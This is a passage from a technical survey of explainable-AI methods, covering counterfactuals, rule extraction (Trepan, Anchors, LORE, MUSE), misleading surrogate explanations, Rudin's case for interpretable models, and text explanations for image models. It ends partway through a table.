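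The Court ruled in February 2025 that she was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. A complex mathematical formula alone doesn't meet this standard, and neither does a detailed description of every step. The Court added that the Austrian court handling the case could find it sufficient to tell her to what extent a change in her data would have led to a different result.

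The Court's judgment supports counterfactuals, but doesn't require them or say that one is always enough. Under the judgment, people must also be able to understand which of their data the system used, and "With no missed payments, you would have got the loan" doesn't reveal that income counted too. A lender would be safer giving several counterfactuals and a list of the data it used. If it considers some of this information a trade secret, it has to submit it to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the applicant may see.

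### Points and intervals in an experiment

Few researchers test whether people understand counterfactuals. *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that only 7 per cent of papers proposing counterfactual methods include a user evaluation. In the paper's own experiment, 236 people recruited online estimated Dutch house prices with the help of a model. Each participant was randomly assigned no explanation, feature importance scores from SHAP, a single counterfactual house, or a counterfactual with a range of values for each feature. The explanations were shown as sentences, tables or graphics, also assigned at random.

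| Task | Interval group compared with no explanation | Point counterfactual and feature importance groups compared with no explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate the true price, with the model's price and the explanation in view | Smaller errors | No significant difference |
| Estimate the true price and predict the model's price, without seeing either | No significant difference | No significant difference |
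| Choose whether the model or oneself makes the estimate, with all features visible | Chose the model more often | No significant difference |
| Make the same choice with three of ten features hidden | No significant difference | No significant difference |

Several earlier studies found that point counterfactuals improve people's performance. This study did not confirm that, but it doesn't show that they are useless either. In the first task, the point group made somewhat smaller errors than the group without explanations, though the difference narrowly missed the usual 0.05 threshold for significance (p = 0.079).

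The results don't establish Röber and colleagues' conclusion that intervals are clearly superior to the other explanations. Only the interval group differed significantly from the group without explanations, and the three types of explanation didn't differ significantly from one another. The results also provide little evidence about understanding. No explanation improved people's predictions of the model's price, which are a test of forward simulation, and people could do better in the first task just by staying closer to the model's price.

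People generally made larger errors when they relied on themselves, so choosing the model more often was probably sensible here, though it isn't always. The researchers never varied the model's accuracy, so the experiment can't show whether intervals would also make people trust a bad model.

### Counterfactuals for a smart home

Trapp and colleagues studied buildings in which explicit rules control the lights, blinds and doors. Their software looks for changes that would have made the right rule fire or stopped the wrong one. It rejects explanations with more than three changes and generally discards those that depend on changes nobody could make, such as different weather. It ranks the rest higher if they involve few changes, recent events, unusual states and few side effects.

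One of their examples is a lamp that is on when a resident expected it to be off. The explanation is that the lamp would have been off if the room had been empty, but the published rules don't support this. Two active rules turn the lamp on, with priorities 4 and 2, and the rule for an empty room has priority 3. Whether high or low numbers take precedence, one of the active rules overrides the empty-room rule and the lamp stays on. The error is easy to find because anyone can apply the rules to an empty room.

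In a test of the explanations, 17 people recruited through personal contacts viewed six confusing scenes in a home or office. In one scene, the lights were at 70 per cent brightness. The causal explanation was that only one person was in the room, and the counterfactual was that the lights would be at 100 per cent if a device were connected to the projector. Participants ranked the causal explanation, the counterfactual and no explanation in order of preference.

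Participants preferred neither causal nor counterfactual explanations overall. They ranked causal explanations first slightly more often than counterfactuals, but also last more often. They preferred causal explanations under time pressure, and counterfactuals when they wanted to change the situation and the suggested change was possible. They rated the language of causal explanations much higher (4.24 compared with 2.94), but the content of counterfactuals marginally higher (3.65 compared with 3.53).

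With 17 participants, the small gap in content could easily be due to chance. The gap in language is more convincing, but it may partly reflect the software's rigid sentence template, which uses "would be" and "if not", rather than counterfactuals in general. The study also measured what people liked, not whether they could predict or control the building better afterwards.

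## Rules and rule sets that stand in for a model

A rule covers a whole group of applications that get the same decision. With the loan formula, for example, one rule is that the bank refuses everyone who has at least one missed payment and an income below 46 thousand. A counterfactual, by contrast, describes one other application that the bank would approve.

A rule can be local, explaining one decision and applying only to inputs that meet its conditions. It can also belong to a global rule set, a surrogate that imitates the model on every input. Or it can be part of a rule-based model, where the rules make the decisions and there is no separate model to explain. Bodria and colleagues label rule methods as local or global, and as post-hoc or built into the model.

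Readers need to know whether a rule is local or part of a global rule set, because the wording may be identical. As a local rule, the statement about missed payments implies nothing about an applicant who earns 50 thousand and has missed two payments. If it were the only ground for refusal in a global rule set, that applicant would expect approval, but the formula gives a score of −0.6.

### Extracting a tree from a network

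*Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1995) introduced Trepan, an early global method that produces a decision tree. The tree is a series of questions in which each answer leads to another question or to a decision. Every route from the top of the tree to a decision is a rule.

Ordinary software learns a tree from past cases and their correct labels. Its lower branches are often poor because few cases reach them. Trepan learns from the network's answers instead, so it can invent as many cases as it needs:

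1. It runs the network on the training cases and replaces their labels with the network's answers.
2. It picks the branch where a further question could improve fidelity most. The priority of a branch is the share of cases that reach it × (1 − its fidelity). A branch with 10 per cent of cases and a fidelity of 0.5 scores 0.05, so it comes before one with 40 per cent of cases and a fidelity of 0.9, which scores 0.04.
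3. It generates cases that would reach this branch, asks the network to classify them, and chooses the question that best separates the network's answers. Each choice rests on at least 1,000 cases.
4. It closes a branch when the network almost always gives the same answer there, and stops at 15 questions.

A question can have the form "at least two of these three conditions hold", which would take several ordinary questions to express.

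Craven and Shavlik compared the extracted trees with trees that C4.5, a standard program, learned directly from the data. All figures are percentages of test cases.

| Task | Network accuracy | C4.5 tree accuracy | Trepan tree accuracy | Trepan fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5 | 71.0 | 81.8 | 94.1 |
| Promoters (DNA that starts gene activity) | 90.6 | 84.4 | 87.6 | 85.7 |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1 | 90.3 | 91.4 | 92.4 |
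| Votes in Congress | 92.2 | 89.2 | 90.8 | 95.9 |

The extracted trees were also compact. For protein-coding DNA, Trepan's trees averaged 10 questions and C4.5's averaged 155, although Trepan's questions were longer.

Fidelity figures like these can hide how poorly a tree reproduces the network's mistakes. In a task with two possible answers, the tree and the network disagree only when exactly one of them is right. For promoters, the network was wrong on 9.4 per cent of cases, the tree was wrong on 12.4 per cent, and they disagreed on 14.3 per cent. Both were therefore wrong on (9.4 + 12.4 − 14.3) / 2 = 3.75 per cent. The tree repeated only about 40 per cent of the network's errors, so somebody studying it to find out where the network goes wrong would miss the rest. For the votes, the same calculation gives 83 per cent.

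### Precision and coverage

A local rule doesn't have to imitate the model everywhere, so it should be judged by its precision and coverage, not by its fidelity over all inputs. Precision is the share of inputs meeting the rule's conditions that get the decision the rule explains. Coverage is the share of all inputs that meet the conditions.

Suppose a bank has ten applicants:

| Applicant | Income | Missed payments | Score | Decision |
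|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 1 | −0.8 | Refused |
| 2 | 40 | 1 | −0.3 | Refused |
| 3 | 20 | 2 | −2.1 | Refused |
| 4 | 44 | 3 | −1.7 | Refused |
| 5 | 50 | 2 | −0.6 | Refused |
| 6 | 60 | 1 | 0.7 | Approved |
| 7 | 20 | 0 | −0.5 | Refused |
| 8 | 35 | 0 | 0.25 | Approved |
| 9 | 40 | 0 | 0.5 | Approved |
| 10 | 55 | 0 | 1.25 | Approved |

Three rules could explain why the bank refused applicant 1:

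| Rule for refusal | Applicants who meet it | Coverage | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one missed payment and income below 46 | 1–4 | 40% | 4 of 4, or 100% |
| At least one missed payment | 1–6 | 60% | 5 of 6, or 83% |
| Income below 46 | 1–4 and 7–9 | 70% | 5 of 7, or 71% |

The shorter rules cover more people but have exceptions. If the bank requires a precision of at least 95 per cent, it has to use the long rule. If 80 per cent is enough, "at least one missed payment" is the better choice because it has higher coverage.

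Like fidelity, precision depends on which applicants are in the table. Without applicant 6, the rule "at least one missed payment" would also reach 100 per cent precision, but only the longer rule holds for every possible applicant.

The long rule shows that a raise to 45 thousand would not help applicant 1 as long as the missed payment remains on record, which the attributions of +1.5 and −0.8 do not show. A reader can also apply the rule to other people without arithmetic.

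The bank may still refuse an applicant whom the rule doesn't cover, however. Someone who earns 28 thousand and has one missed payment also meets the rule's conditions. If they cleared the missed payment, the rule would no longer apply, but their score would be −0.1 and the bank would refuse them again.

### Anchors

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, turned this trade-off into a search. An anchor is a rule that the input x satisfies and that almost guarantees the model's decision. D is a distribution of altered versions of x, and z is one such version:

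precision(A) = P(f(z) = f(x), given that z satisfies A)

coverage(A) = P(z satisfies A)

The method looks for the rule with the highest coverage among those whose precision reaches a target τ with probability at least 1 − δ. Ribeiro and colleagues set τ to 0.95 and δ to 0.05. The second probability is necessary because the software can only estimate precision from samples. The search works as follows:

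1. Start with an empty rule, which every input satisfies.
2. Create candidates by adding one condition that is true of x, such as "at least one missed payment".
3. For each candidate, sample altered inputs that satisfy it and count how often the model repeats its decision. Each estimate has an upper and a lower bound.
4. Take more samples for the leading candidates and their closest rivals until the bounds separate them well enough. This saves runs of the model on candidates that are clearly worse.
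5. Keep the ten best candidates and extend each by another condition. Once a candidate's lower bound passes 0.95, it counts as an anchor.
6. Discard candidates with less coverage than the best anchor so far, since further conditions can only lower coverage. When none remain, return the best anchor.

*MAnchors* (2025) keeps these definitions but speeds up the search by reusing and transforming stored rules.

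The software alters text and tables differently. For text, it replaces words outside the rule with random words of the same grammatical type. For tables, it keeps the values in the columns named in the rule and samples the rest of the row. In one example, a model of loans from the company Lending Club predicted a bad loan for anyone with a credit score of 649 or less. For scores between 649 and 699, the rule for a good loan also required a loan amount between 5,400 and 10,000 dollars.

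An anchor can be correct and still leave out an interaction. The review classifier from the earlier negation example gives a negative score to any review with "not", so the anchor for "not good" would be just "not". A reader could use this anchor to correctly predict the classifier's response to other reviews with "not", but would not learn that "good" counts in favour of a review when "not" is absent.

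Ribeiro and colleagues measured the rules' precision on unseen rows from three tables, with three models for each table. Average precision ranged from 93.4 to 99.7 per cent, so the rules largely held for real people. Average coverage ranged from 28.6 per cent down to 1.1 per cent. The lowest figure was for a neural network that predicted re-arrest, where a typical rule applied to about one person in ninety. A well-chosen set of rules covers more people. For another re-arrest model, a single anchor covered 4.8 per cent of people on average, but ten anchors selected for little overlap covered about half.

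Coverage is lowest near the model's decision boundary. In one example, a model gave a man a 57 per cent probability of earning more than 50,000 dollars. His anchor needed conditions on nine of the twelve facts in his record, including his age, race, job and education. The anchor shows little except that the decision was close.

A rule can also omit an important word if the text repeats it often, as *A Sea of Words* (2022) shows in its analysis of Anchors for text. Suppose a classifier labels a review negative whenever it contains "awful", and the software has a 50 per cent chance of replacing each word. In a review with five copies of "awful", at least one remains in 31 of 32 samples, or 97 per cent. Even the empty rule then meets the 95 per cent target, so the explanation doesn't mention the only word that affects the label.

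### LORE: a small tree around one input

*Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems* (Guidotti, Pedreschi and colleagues, 2018) introduces LORE, a method that explains a decision with a rule and counterfactuals. LORE fits a small decision tree to the model's behaviour near one input.

It first generates about 1,000 neighbours with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly mixes and mutates copies of the input and keeps the best. Half the neighbours should get the same decision as the input x, and half a different one. For the first half, the score of a neighbour z is

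fitness(z) = [1 if the decisions match] + (1 − distance from x) − [1 if z = x]

A neighbour at distance 0.1 with the same decision scores 1.9, while an exact copy scores only 1 because the last term penalises copies. For the other half of the neighbours, the first term rewards a different decision. Using both halves concentrates the neighbours around the decision boundary, whereas LIME's random samples may mostly fall on one side of it.

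LORE then trains a decision tree on the neighbours and the model's decisions about them. The path that x takes through the tree becomes the rule. Paths to the opposite decision become counterfactual rules, and LORE keeps those with the fewest conditions that x does not meet.

In one of Guidotti and colleagues' examples, a lender refuses a 22-year-old clerk with an income of 800. The clerk's path through the decision tree gives the rule "if age is 25 or under, job is clerk, and income is 900 or less, then refuse". Four paths lead to approval. LORE keeps the two that require only one change, either an income above 900 or a different kind of job, and drops the two that require two changes.

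A counterfactual rule covers a range, such as any income above 900, which avoids some of the problems of single values. But the rule describes LORE's tree, and the model may decide differently. In tests on three datasets, the tree matched the model's decision on the original input 96 per cent of the time. When Guidotti and colleagues changed inputs to follow the counterfactual rules and ran the model on them, the model gave the predicted new decision only 59 per cent of the time. One likely reason is that LORE changes the values just enough to cross the tree's boundary, so a small error in that boundary is enough to make the counterfactual wrong. Software should therefore run every such counterfactual through the model before showing it to anyone.

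Random sampling also makes the rules unstable. Guidotti and colleagues explained each decision ten times and compared the rules by dividing the number of columns they shared by the number that appeared in either one. For one type of model on German credit data, the average was 0.82 for LORE and 0.32 for Anchors. For the same type of model on data about defendants, it was 0.71 for LORE and 0.70 for Anchors. At 0.32, an applicant who asks twice could get two quite different reasons, even if both rules are precise.

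The same paper compared LORE with a single global tree for all inputs. On the defendant data, the global tree was 12 questions deep, while LORE's trees averaged 4.7. The global tree matched the model on 90 per cent of the inputs to be explained, compared with 94 per cent for LORE. LORE's local trees are easier to read here, but each describes only one neighbourhood.

LoRMIkA (Local Rule-based Model Interpretability with k-optimal Associations) also starts from neighbours of one input. It returns several rules for the decision, as well as counterfactual rules, and users can rank them by coverage or another measure.

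### Decision sets: fidelity against length and overlap

A global rule set should be short, agree with the model and give one clear answer for each case. *Faithful and Customizable Explanations of Black Box Models* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2019) combines these aims in one objective. Its method, MUSE, produces decision sets, which are unordered collections of if-then rules.

The ten loan applicants show why the aims conflict. A short set might have two rules: refuse if there are missed payments, and approve if there are none. An exact set could refuse anyone with

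- at least one missed payment and an income below 46,
- at least two missed payments and an income below 62, or
- an income below 30,

and approve everyone else by default.

| | Short set | Exact set |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions | 2 | 5 |
| Applicants who meet more than one rule | 0 | 2 |
| Applicants who meet at least one rule | 10 | 6 |
| Disagreements with the formula | 2 | 0 |

If we count only conditions and disagreements, weighted equally, the short set has a penalty of 4 and the exact set 5. If a disagreement counts three times as much as a condition, the penalties are 8 and 5, so the exact set has the lower penalty. The exact set is exact only for this table. Someone with three missed payments and an income of 70 needs another rule, because the formula's boundary slopes and rules can only approximate it in steps.

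MUSE maximizes a weighted sum of five such terms:

λ₁f₁(R) + λ₂f₂(R) + λ₃f₃(R) + λ₄f₄(R) + λ₅f₅(R)

R is the decision set and the λs are the weights. All but one of the terms reward few conditions, little overlap between rules, many covered cases and few disagreements with the model. In a MUSE explanation, an outer condition picks out a group, such as patients who smoke, and inner rules describe the model's decisions within that group. The remaining term discourages using the same column at both levels. MUSE also has fixed limits on the number of rules and groups, which Lakkaraju and colleagues set at 20 and five.

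Finding the best rule set exactly is impractical, so MUSE improves a set step by step by deleting and exchanging rules. The result is guaranteed to score at least about a fifth of the best possible value on the objective, which is a weak guarantee in practice. On a neural network that predicts depression, MUSE reached a fidelity of about 80 per cent with an average of 10 conditions per rule, while the other methods needed at least 20.

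Users can also choose the outer columns, so a doctor interested in exercise and smoking gets a set organized by those two habits. In a study with 33 people, those who used MUSE's rules answered 94.5 per cent of questions about the model correctly, compared with 89.2 and 83.7 per cent for two other kinds of rule set. Another 11 people used versions organized around the question. They got 98.3 per cent right and took 78 seconds instead of 160. The researchers marked answers against the rules, not the network, so the study shows only that people could read the rules. A participant could score 100 per cent and still be wrong about the network wherever the rules were wrong.

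*MAGIX* (Puri, Gupta and colleagues, 2017) builds a global rule set from local explanations. According to *Information-theoretic Evolution of Model Agnostic Global Explanations* (2021), the method uses LIME to collect conditions that matter for individual decisions, then combines them into rules with a genetic algorithm. The algorithm scores rules by mutual information, the measure that GNNExplainer uses for subgraphs. Starting from LIME's conditions makes the search manageable, but a condition that LIME misses never reaches the genetic algorithm.

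### Rules for images need names

A rule about a table can refer to its columns, but an image has only pixels, so Ribeiro and colleagues used superpixels as conditions. To explain why a network labelled a photograph "beagle", they kept some patches of the dog and covered the rest with parts of other images. The network's confidence stayed above 90 per cent even when the dog appeared to be underwater, in the sky or attached to a human body. This is evidence that the network didn't need legs or a plausible setting to recognize a beagle.

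But "if these four patches are present" is a rule about a single photograph. The patches don't exist in other pictures, so a reader can't apply the rule elsewhere, and Ribeiro and colleagues warn against comparing such explanations across images. The rule's precision is also measured on strange composites that the network would never normally receive. *GANchors* (2019) addresses this by using a generative model to fill in the rest of the image realistically, but it doesn't name the patches.

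If its parts were named, an image could be represented as a row in a table, with columns such as "yellow beak" and "red eye". Guidotti and colleagues suggest extending LORE to images this way. Two methods from the section on heatmaps provide part of what this requires. ConEx (2026) finds named attributes, and CHiQPM (2025) comes closer to a rule-based model because it bases its decisions on a few shared features.

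Rules that refer to named parts have an added source of error, because other software has to detect the parts. Suppose a network classifies every photograph that shows a yellow beak as a hornbill, and a detector finds yellow beaks in 100 photographs but is wrong about 10 of them. If the network classifies those 10 as something else, the rule "yellow beak, therefore hornbill" has a measured precision of 90 per cent, even though it always holds for the network.

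### One prediction as rules, a radar chart and a list

Precise rules can still be unpleasant to read. *Enhancing the Interpretability of Rule-Based Explanations Through Information Retrieval* (Umbrico, Coraci and colleagues, 2025) studies a model with 301 rules that predicts the risk of arm swelling after radiotherapy for breast cancer. Several rules can apply to one patient. Thirty people, some of them AI experts, saw predictions for four realistic patients in three forms: the raw rules, a radar chart of risk factors, and a list of factors with percentages.

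Participants rated each form from 1 to 5. The raw rules scored significantly lower than the chart and the list for interpretability and usefulness. Scores for the chart and the list did not differ significantly, and neither did the ratings of experts and non-experts.

The chart and the list contain different information from the rules, so this comparison does not test the display alone. Umbrico and colleagues grouped related columns, such as all those about smoking, into factors and then computed a weight for each factor. A raw rule includes thresholds. The list might show a body mass index of 32.5 with a weight of 85 per cent, but not the value at which the prediction would change or whether the index raised the risk.

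The weights are also questionable. Umbrico and colleagues borrow a formula from search engines that gives high scores to words found often in a few documents. They treat rules as documents and factors as words, then reverse the scores to rank factors common to many rules highest. Suppose seven rules of equal length and coverage apply to a patient, and a factor appears once in s of them. Before the reversal, its score is proportional to s × log(7/s), which is 1.9 for one rule, 2.5 for three and 0 for all seven. So after the reversal, a factor in three rules gets a lower weight than a factor in only one.

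The experiment measured how easy people found the displays, not whether they learned anything correct from them. It is good evidence that people dislike raw rules. A designer could respond by shortening or grouping the rules while keeping their thresholds.

### Does a surrogate that agrees explain the model?

The case for global surrogates is that people can study a rule set in place of a model if the two give the same answers on nearly every input. This is reasonable for forward simulation, at least for inputs like those in the test. But matching answers don't show that the model uses the columns that appear in the rules.

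In the earlier example of annual and monthly income, a surrogate that uses one column can agree with a model that uses the other on every real applicant. In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) prove more generally that if a feature acceptable to users is perfectly correlated with a prohibited one, a surrogate based on the acceptable feature has perfect fidelity to a model based on the prohibited one.

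They then tested whether this misleads people. They asked 47 law students which facts a model for bail decisions should and shouldn't use. The students most clearly wanted to exclude race and gender, and most wanted to include previous time in jail and previous failures to appear in court. The researchers built a classifier that used race and gender but neither of the two facts the students most wanted, and three rule sets that imitated it. They showed 41 of the students either the classifier's own rules or one of the imitations, and asked whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

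| What participants saw | Fidelity | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier itself | 100% | 9.1% |
| Rules with race, gender and the wanted facts | 98.9% | 10% |
| Rules with none of these | 97.3% | 70% |
| Rules with the wanted facts, without race or gender | 98.2% | 88% |

Each group had only about ten people, but the differences are too large to be due to chance. The students had also read a warning that the explanations showed correlations, not causes. Fidelity did not help them, because it was almost the same for all the rule sets.

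The experiment shows that a company could pass such a test of fidelity and still hide what its model uses. It doesn't show how often ordinary surrogates mislead by accident, because the researchers designed these rules to mislead. Interactive explanations may make such hiding harder. When six other students could ask for rules organized by race or gender, only one of them trusted the model.

Testing a surrogate on unusual inputs can also reveal the difference. Trepan generates each column's value separately, so some of its invented applicants would have annual and monthly incomes that don't match. The network's outputs for these applicants would show which column it uses. The drawback is that the tree partly describes how the network treats applicants who couldn't exist.

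### Using the simple model itself

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that people should use readable models for important decisions instead of building surrogates. If an explanation matched the model completely, she reasons, nobody would need the original model. If it matches 90 per cent of the time, it is wrong in one case out of ten, and a user can't tell which.

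Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial system that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organization ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores, found that race helped to predict them, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that age and criminal history are correlated with race, so COMPAS may not depend on race except through those correlations. ProPublica's surrogate may therefore have included race although COMPAS didn't use it, which is the reverse of the bail experiment, where the surrogate left out race although the model used it.

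COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information. If people enter each one wrongly 1 per cent of the time, about 73 per cent of forms with 130 entries contain at least one error. Rudin reports that a model with three rules, based only on age and past crimes, is as accurate as COMPAS. She argues that simple models often match complex ones on tables with meaningful columns, and that companies prefer complex models partly because they can't easily charge for three rules. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) repeats her proposal to ban black boxes in high-stakes decisions unless the deployer proves that no readable model has similar accuracy.

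I find this convincing for decisions like bail and loans, where somebody can test a readable model on the same table before choosing. But the readable model is sometimes less accurate. In Craven and Shavlik's tests, replacing the network with the extracted tree would have lowered accuracy by between 1.4 and 3 percentage points. That loss may be acceptable for a loan but not for a diagnosis of heart disease.

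The argument is weaker against local rules. An anchor can be correct for everyone it covers and still be unable to replace the model, because it doesn't apply to anyone else. The argument is also harder to apply to photographs and text, for which Ribeiro and colleagues consider almost no rule-based system suitable. Rudin accepts that deep learning has a large advantage in computer vision, but believes that engineers can build some readability into such networks without losing accuracy.

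Being able to read a model also doesn't show whether its decisions are fair. If a court adopted the bail rules that 88 per cent of students trusted, it would no longer have a hidden model to explain. The rules would not mention race or gender, but they would give 98.2 per cent of defendants the same result as the classifier that used both. To check whether the decisions were fair, the court would have to compare them across groups, which it could also have done with the original classifier.

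## Text that explains a decision about an image

A rule about a photograph needs names for its parts, and so does a sentence. A sentence can also connect the parts, as in "because he is pushing a lawn mower". But text that explains an answer about an image can be one of three things. A caption describes what is in the image. A justification gives reasons why the answer is right. An account of the model identifies what the model used to reach the answer. Suppose a classifier labels a photograph "western grebe", a kind of water bird:

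| Kind of text | Example | When it is false |
|---|---|---|
| Caption | A large bird with a white neck is in the water. | The photograph shows something else. |
| Justification | This is a western grebe because it has a long white neck, a pointed yellow beak and a red eye. | The bird lacks these features, or another species shares them all. |
| Account of the model | The classifier answered "western grebe" because of the red eye. | The classifier relied on something else, such as the water. |

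If the classifier recognized the bird only by the water, the caption and the justification would still be true. But a reader who mistook the justification for a description of how the classifier decided would wrongly expect it to recognize a grebe on land.

Hendricks, Akata and colleagues (2016) drew most of these distinctions in *Generating Visual Explanations*. They separated descriptions, which depend only on the image, from definitions, which depend only on the class and so are the same for every photograph of a species. They also contrasted justification with "introspection", such as stating that a certain filter in the network had a high activation. They chose to generate justifications because people who aren't experts in computer vision might find them more useful. Rodis and colleagues still sort multimodal methods by whether they aim for justification or introspection.

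### Sentences about birds

Hendricks and colleagues used 11,788 photographs of 200 North American bird species, each with five sentences that people had written for an earlier project. Those people had described the birds, and nobody had asked them why a bird belonged to its species. A network then learned to write a sentence one word at a time, given the photograph, the species that a classifier had predicted and the words so far. Training reduced

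loss = −log P(human sentence | image, species) − λ × expected P(species | generated sentence)

The first part trains the network to reproduce what people wrote about the photograph. For the second part, a separate text classifier predicts the species from the generated sentence alone. "A white bird with grey wings" fits many species and gets a small reward, while "an all black bird with a bright red eye" points to the bronzed cowbird and gets a larger one. λ sets the weight of this reward. Because word choice is discrete, the software can't compute the gradient of the reward directly. Instead, it samples sentences and makes each one more likely in proportion to its reward.

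The researchers compared five versions of the model that writes the explanations. CIDEr measures how similar a generated sentence is to the human sentences about the same photograph, with more weight on unusual phrases. The species rank is the position of the correct species when all 200 are ordered by how closely their human sentences match the generated one. Two experienced bird watchers also ranked the five sentences for each of 91 photographs, from 1 (best explanation) to 5 (worst).

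| What the writer used | CIDEr | Species rank | Bird watchers' rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Species only (definition) | 43.8 | 15.8 | 2.92 |
| Image only (description) | 42.0 | 24.4 | 3.11 |
| Image and species | 44.7 | 17.7 | 2.97 |
| Image and reward | 51.9 | 19.8 | 3.22 |
| Image, species and reward | 56.7 | 13.1 | 2.78 |

The full version came first on every measure, but the bird watchers preferred it only slightly. Its average rank was 2.78, only a little better than the 3 that five ranks always average. The definition, which doesn't use the photograph, came second. But a definition can be wrong about an individual bird. The one for the downy woodpecker mentions a red spot on the head, which one of the photographed woodpeckers doesn't have.

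None of these measures shows whether the classifier used the features mentioned in the sentence. Another experiment suggests that the text generator can mention features based on the species name alone. When Hendricks and colleagues gave it a photograph of a cliff swallow labeled "painted bunting", it described a small bird with a red belly and a blue head. If a classifier made this mistake, the user would receive a confident explanation supporting the wrong species.

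### Adding a region to the sentence

Park, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Multimodal Explanations*, collected sentences that people had written as explanations, along with the image regions that supported them. They built two datasets:

| | VQA-X | ACT-X |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Answer a question about an image | Name the activity in an image |
| Images | 28,180 | 18,030 |
| Written explanations | 41,817 | 54,090 |
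| Average length in words | 8.6 | 14.0 |
| Human-marked regions | 6,000 | 6,000 |

VQA-X was built to avoid questions such as "What colour is the banana?", whose answers are hard to explain, and to favour those that a person would need to be at least nine years old to answer. It also includes pairs of similar images for which the same question has different answers, so a memorized explanation would be wrong for one of them. According to *Attentive Explanations* (2017), an earlier version of the work, annotators wrote the clause that would follow "because". For ACT-X, they completed the sentence "I can tell the person is doing (action) because", using at least ten words and without naming the activity. Other annotators outlined the regions that best justified the answer.

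The people who wrote these explanations all saw the correct answer rather than a model's decision. A model trained on the data therefore learns to justify answers as people would. The same is true of other datasets that Rodis and colleagues list, such as VCR, which has 290,000 multiple-choice questions about images and a written rationale for each correct answer.

Park and colleagues' model, PJ-X, first answers the question. A second part of the network then takes the image, question and answer, and gives each cell of a 14 by 14 grid a score a. It turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

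αᵢ = exp(aᵢ) / (exp(a₁) + exp(a₂) + … + exp(a₁₉₆))

A cell with a score of 2 gets 7.4 times the weight of a cell with a score of 0. The network uses these weights to average the image features and writes the sentence from the result. A heatmap of the weights shows the region the model points to. PJ-X was trained only on people's sentences and the correct answers, not on the regions people had marked.

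Its regions still resembled the human ones, with a rank correlation of 0.34 on VQA-X and 0.39 on ACT-X. But the part of the network that produces the answer has a separate map of weights, whose correlation with the human regions was only 0.22 on VQA-X and 0.01 on ACT-X. The displayed region shows which cells the network used to write the sentence, after the answer was already fixed. It matches the human regions more closely than the map used for answering does, so it may be more plausible and less faithful.

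People evaluated the generated text in two tests. In the first, three judges compared generated sentences with human-written ones for cases that the model had answered correctly. The table shows how often at least two judges rated the generated sentence as good as the human one or better. In the second, people saw the image, the correct answer and the explanation, but not the model's answer, and guessed whether the model had been right, which it had been in half the cases.

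| System | As good as human, VQA-X | As good as human, ACT-X | Right guesses, VQA-X | Right guesses, ACT-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | – | – | 57.5% | 51.5% |
| PJ-X trained on captions | 34.5% | 22.9% | 66.5% | 72.5% |
| PJ-X without pointing | 40.1% | 21.4% | 61.5% | 76.5% |
| Full PJ-X | 45.1% | 38.2% | 70.0% | 80.5% |

Learning to point improved the sentences, and on ACT-X it nearly doubled the share that matched human quality. The guessing results show that the explanation fits the model's answer, but not that it identifies what led to that answer. PJ-X generates its explanation from its own answer, so the text can reveal that answer. If the correct activity is mowing a lawn and the explanation describes a vacuum cleaner, people can tell that the model was wrong.

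### Why one class and not another

Kanehira, Takemoto and colleagues (2018), in *Multimodal Explanations by Predicting Counterfactuality in Videos*, produced contrastive explanations, such as why a video shows a pole vault and not a long jump. The output is an attribute, such as "using pole", together with a box that follows the pole through the video. Their method works as follows:

1. Train a video classifier and then freeze its weights, so that explaining it can't change its decisions.
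2. Train a detector for every pair of a class and an attribute. From the classifier's internal features, it computes a score m for each position and moment.
3. For each attribute, subtract the score for the rejected class from the score for the predicted class.
4. Find the "tube" with the largest total difference. A tube has at most one region per frame, can move only to a neighbouring position between frames, and can start and end at any time.
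5. Show the attributes and tubes with the highest totals.

Suppose the differences for "using pole" at one position are −1, 2, 3, −4 and 1 in five consecutive frames. The best tube at that position covers the second and third frames, with a total of 5. Adding the fourth frame would reduce the total to 1. A standard function converts the best tube's total into a score between 0 and 1, here 0.99. Checking every possible tube would take too long, so the software builds the best one frame by frame.

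Crowd workers labelled the videos with about 40 attributes per dataset and drew boxes around those attributes in the test videos. Kanehira and colleagues used the boxes to test the words in the explanations. They tested the regions by blanking them out and running the classifier again. On a set of sports videos, this lowered the probability of the predicted class in 89 per cent of cases, compared with 76 per cent when they blanked out the centre. For explanations about the three most likely alternatives, the rejected class in the explanation was among the three whose probability rose most in 62 per cent of cases, compared with 45 per cent when they blanked out the centre.

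This test of faithfulness, which neither the bird sentences nor PJ-X had undergone, applies only to the region. The words did worse, because the attribute whose human-drawn box best overlapped the tube matched the one in the explanation only 13 per cent of the time, or 59 per cent if any of the top five counted. The attributes also come from people's labels, and the classifier might not represent "using pole" at all. It could be responding to the pole's straight edge, and blanking out the pole would have the same effect.

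Kanehira and colleagues call their explanations counterfactual and paraphrase them as "X would be classified as B not A" if the evidence were missing. Their test is weaker, because it only requires the score for long jump to rise more than the scores for most other classes when the pole is removed, even if the classifier still doesn't choose long jump.

### Three ways to get text from a current model

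These systems needed a separate network to write the explanation. A vision-language model, which takes an image and a question and writes text, can produce both the answer and the explanation. *Believing without Seeing* (2025) distinguishes writing the reasoning first and then an answer that depends on it, known as chain of thought, from answering first and justifying the answer afterwards, as PJ-X did.

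A third way is to compute attributions with another method and put them into words. Kanehira and colleagues did this with a fixed list of attributes, while a language model could describe a heatmap more freely. That description could be wrong because the heatmap may be unfaithful, or because the writer has to guess which feature in the highlighted pixels the model used. In the earlier age example, a writer who saw only that the eyes were highlighted could not have known whether to mention irises, eyebrows or wrinkles.

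Reasoning that comes before the answer can at least influence it. Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues (2026) tested this influence in *Beyond What They Say*, using 50 questions about recoloured photographs and a small open model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They added misleading cues to each question, placed different texts before the answer and recorded which option the model then favoured.

| Text before the answer | Correct answers out of 50 |
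|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| The model's reasoning with the misleading cues | 3 |
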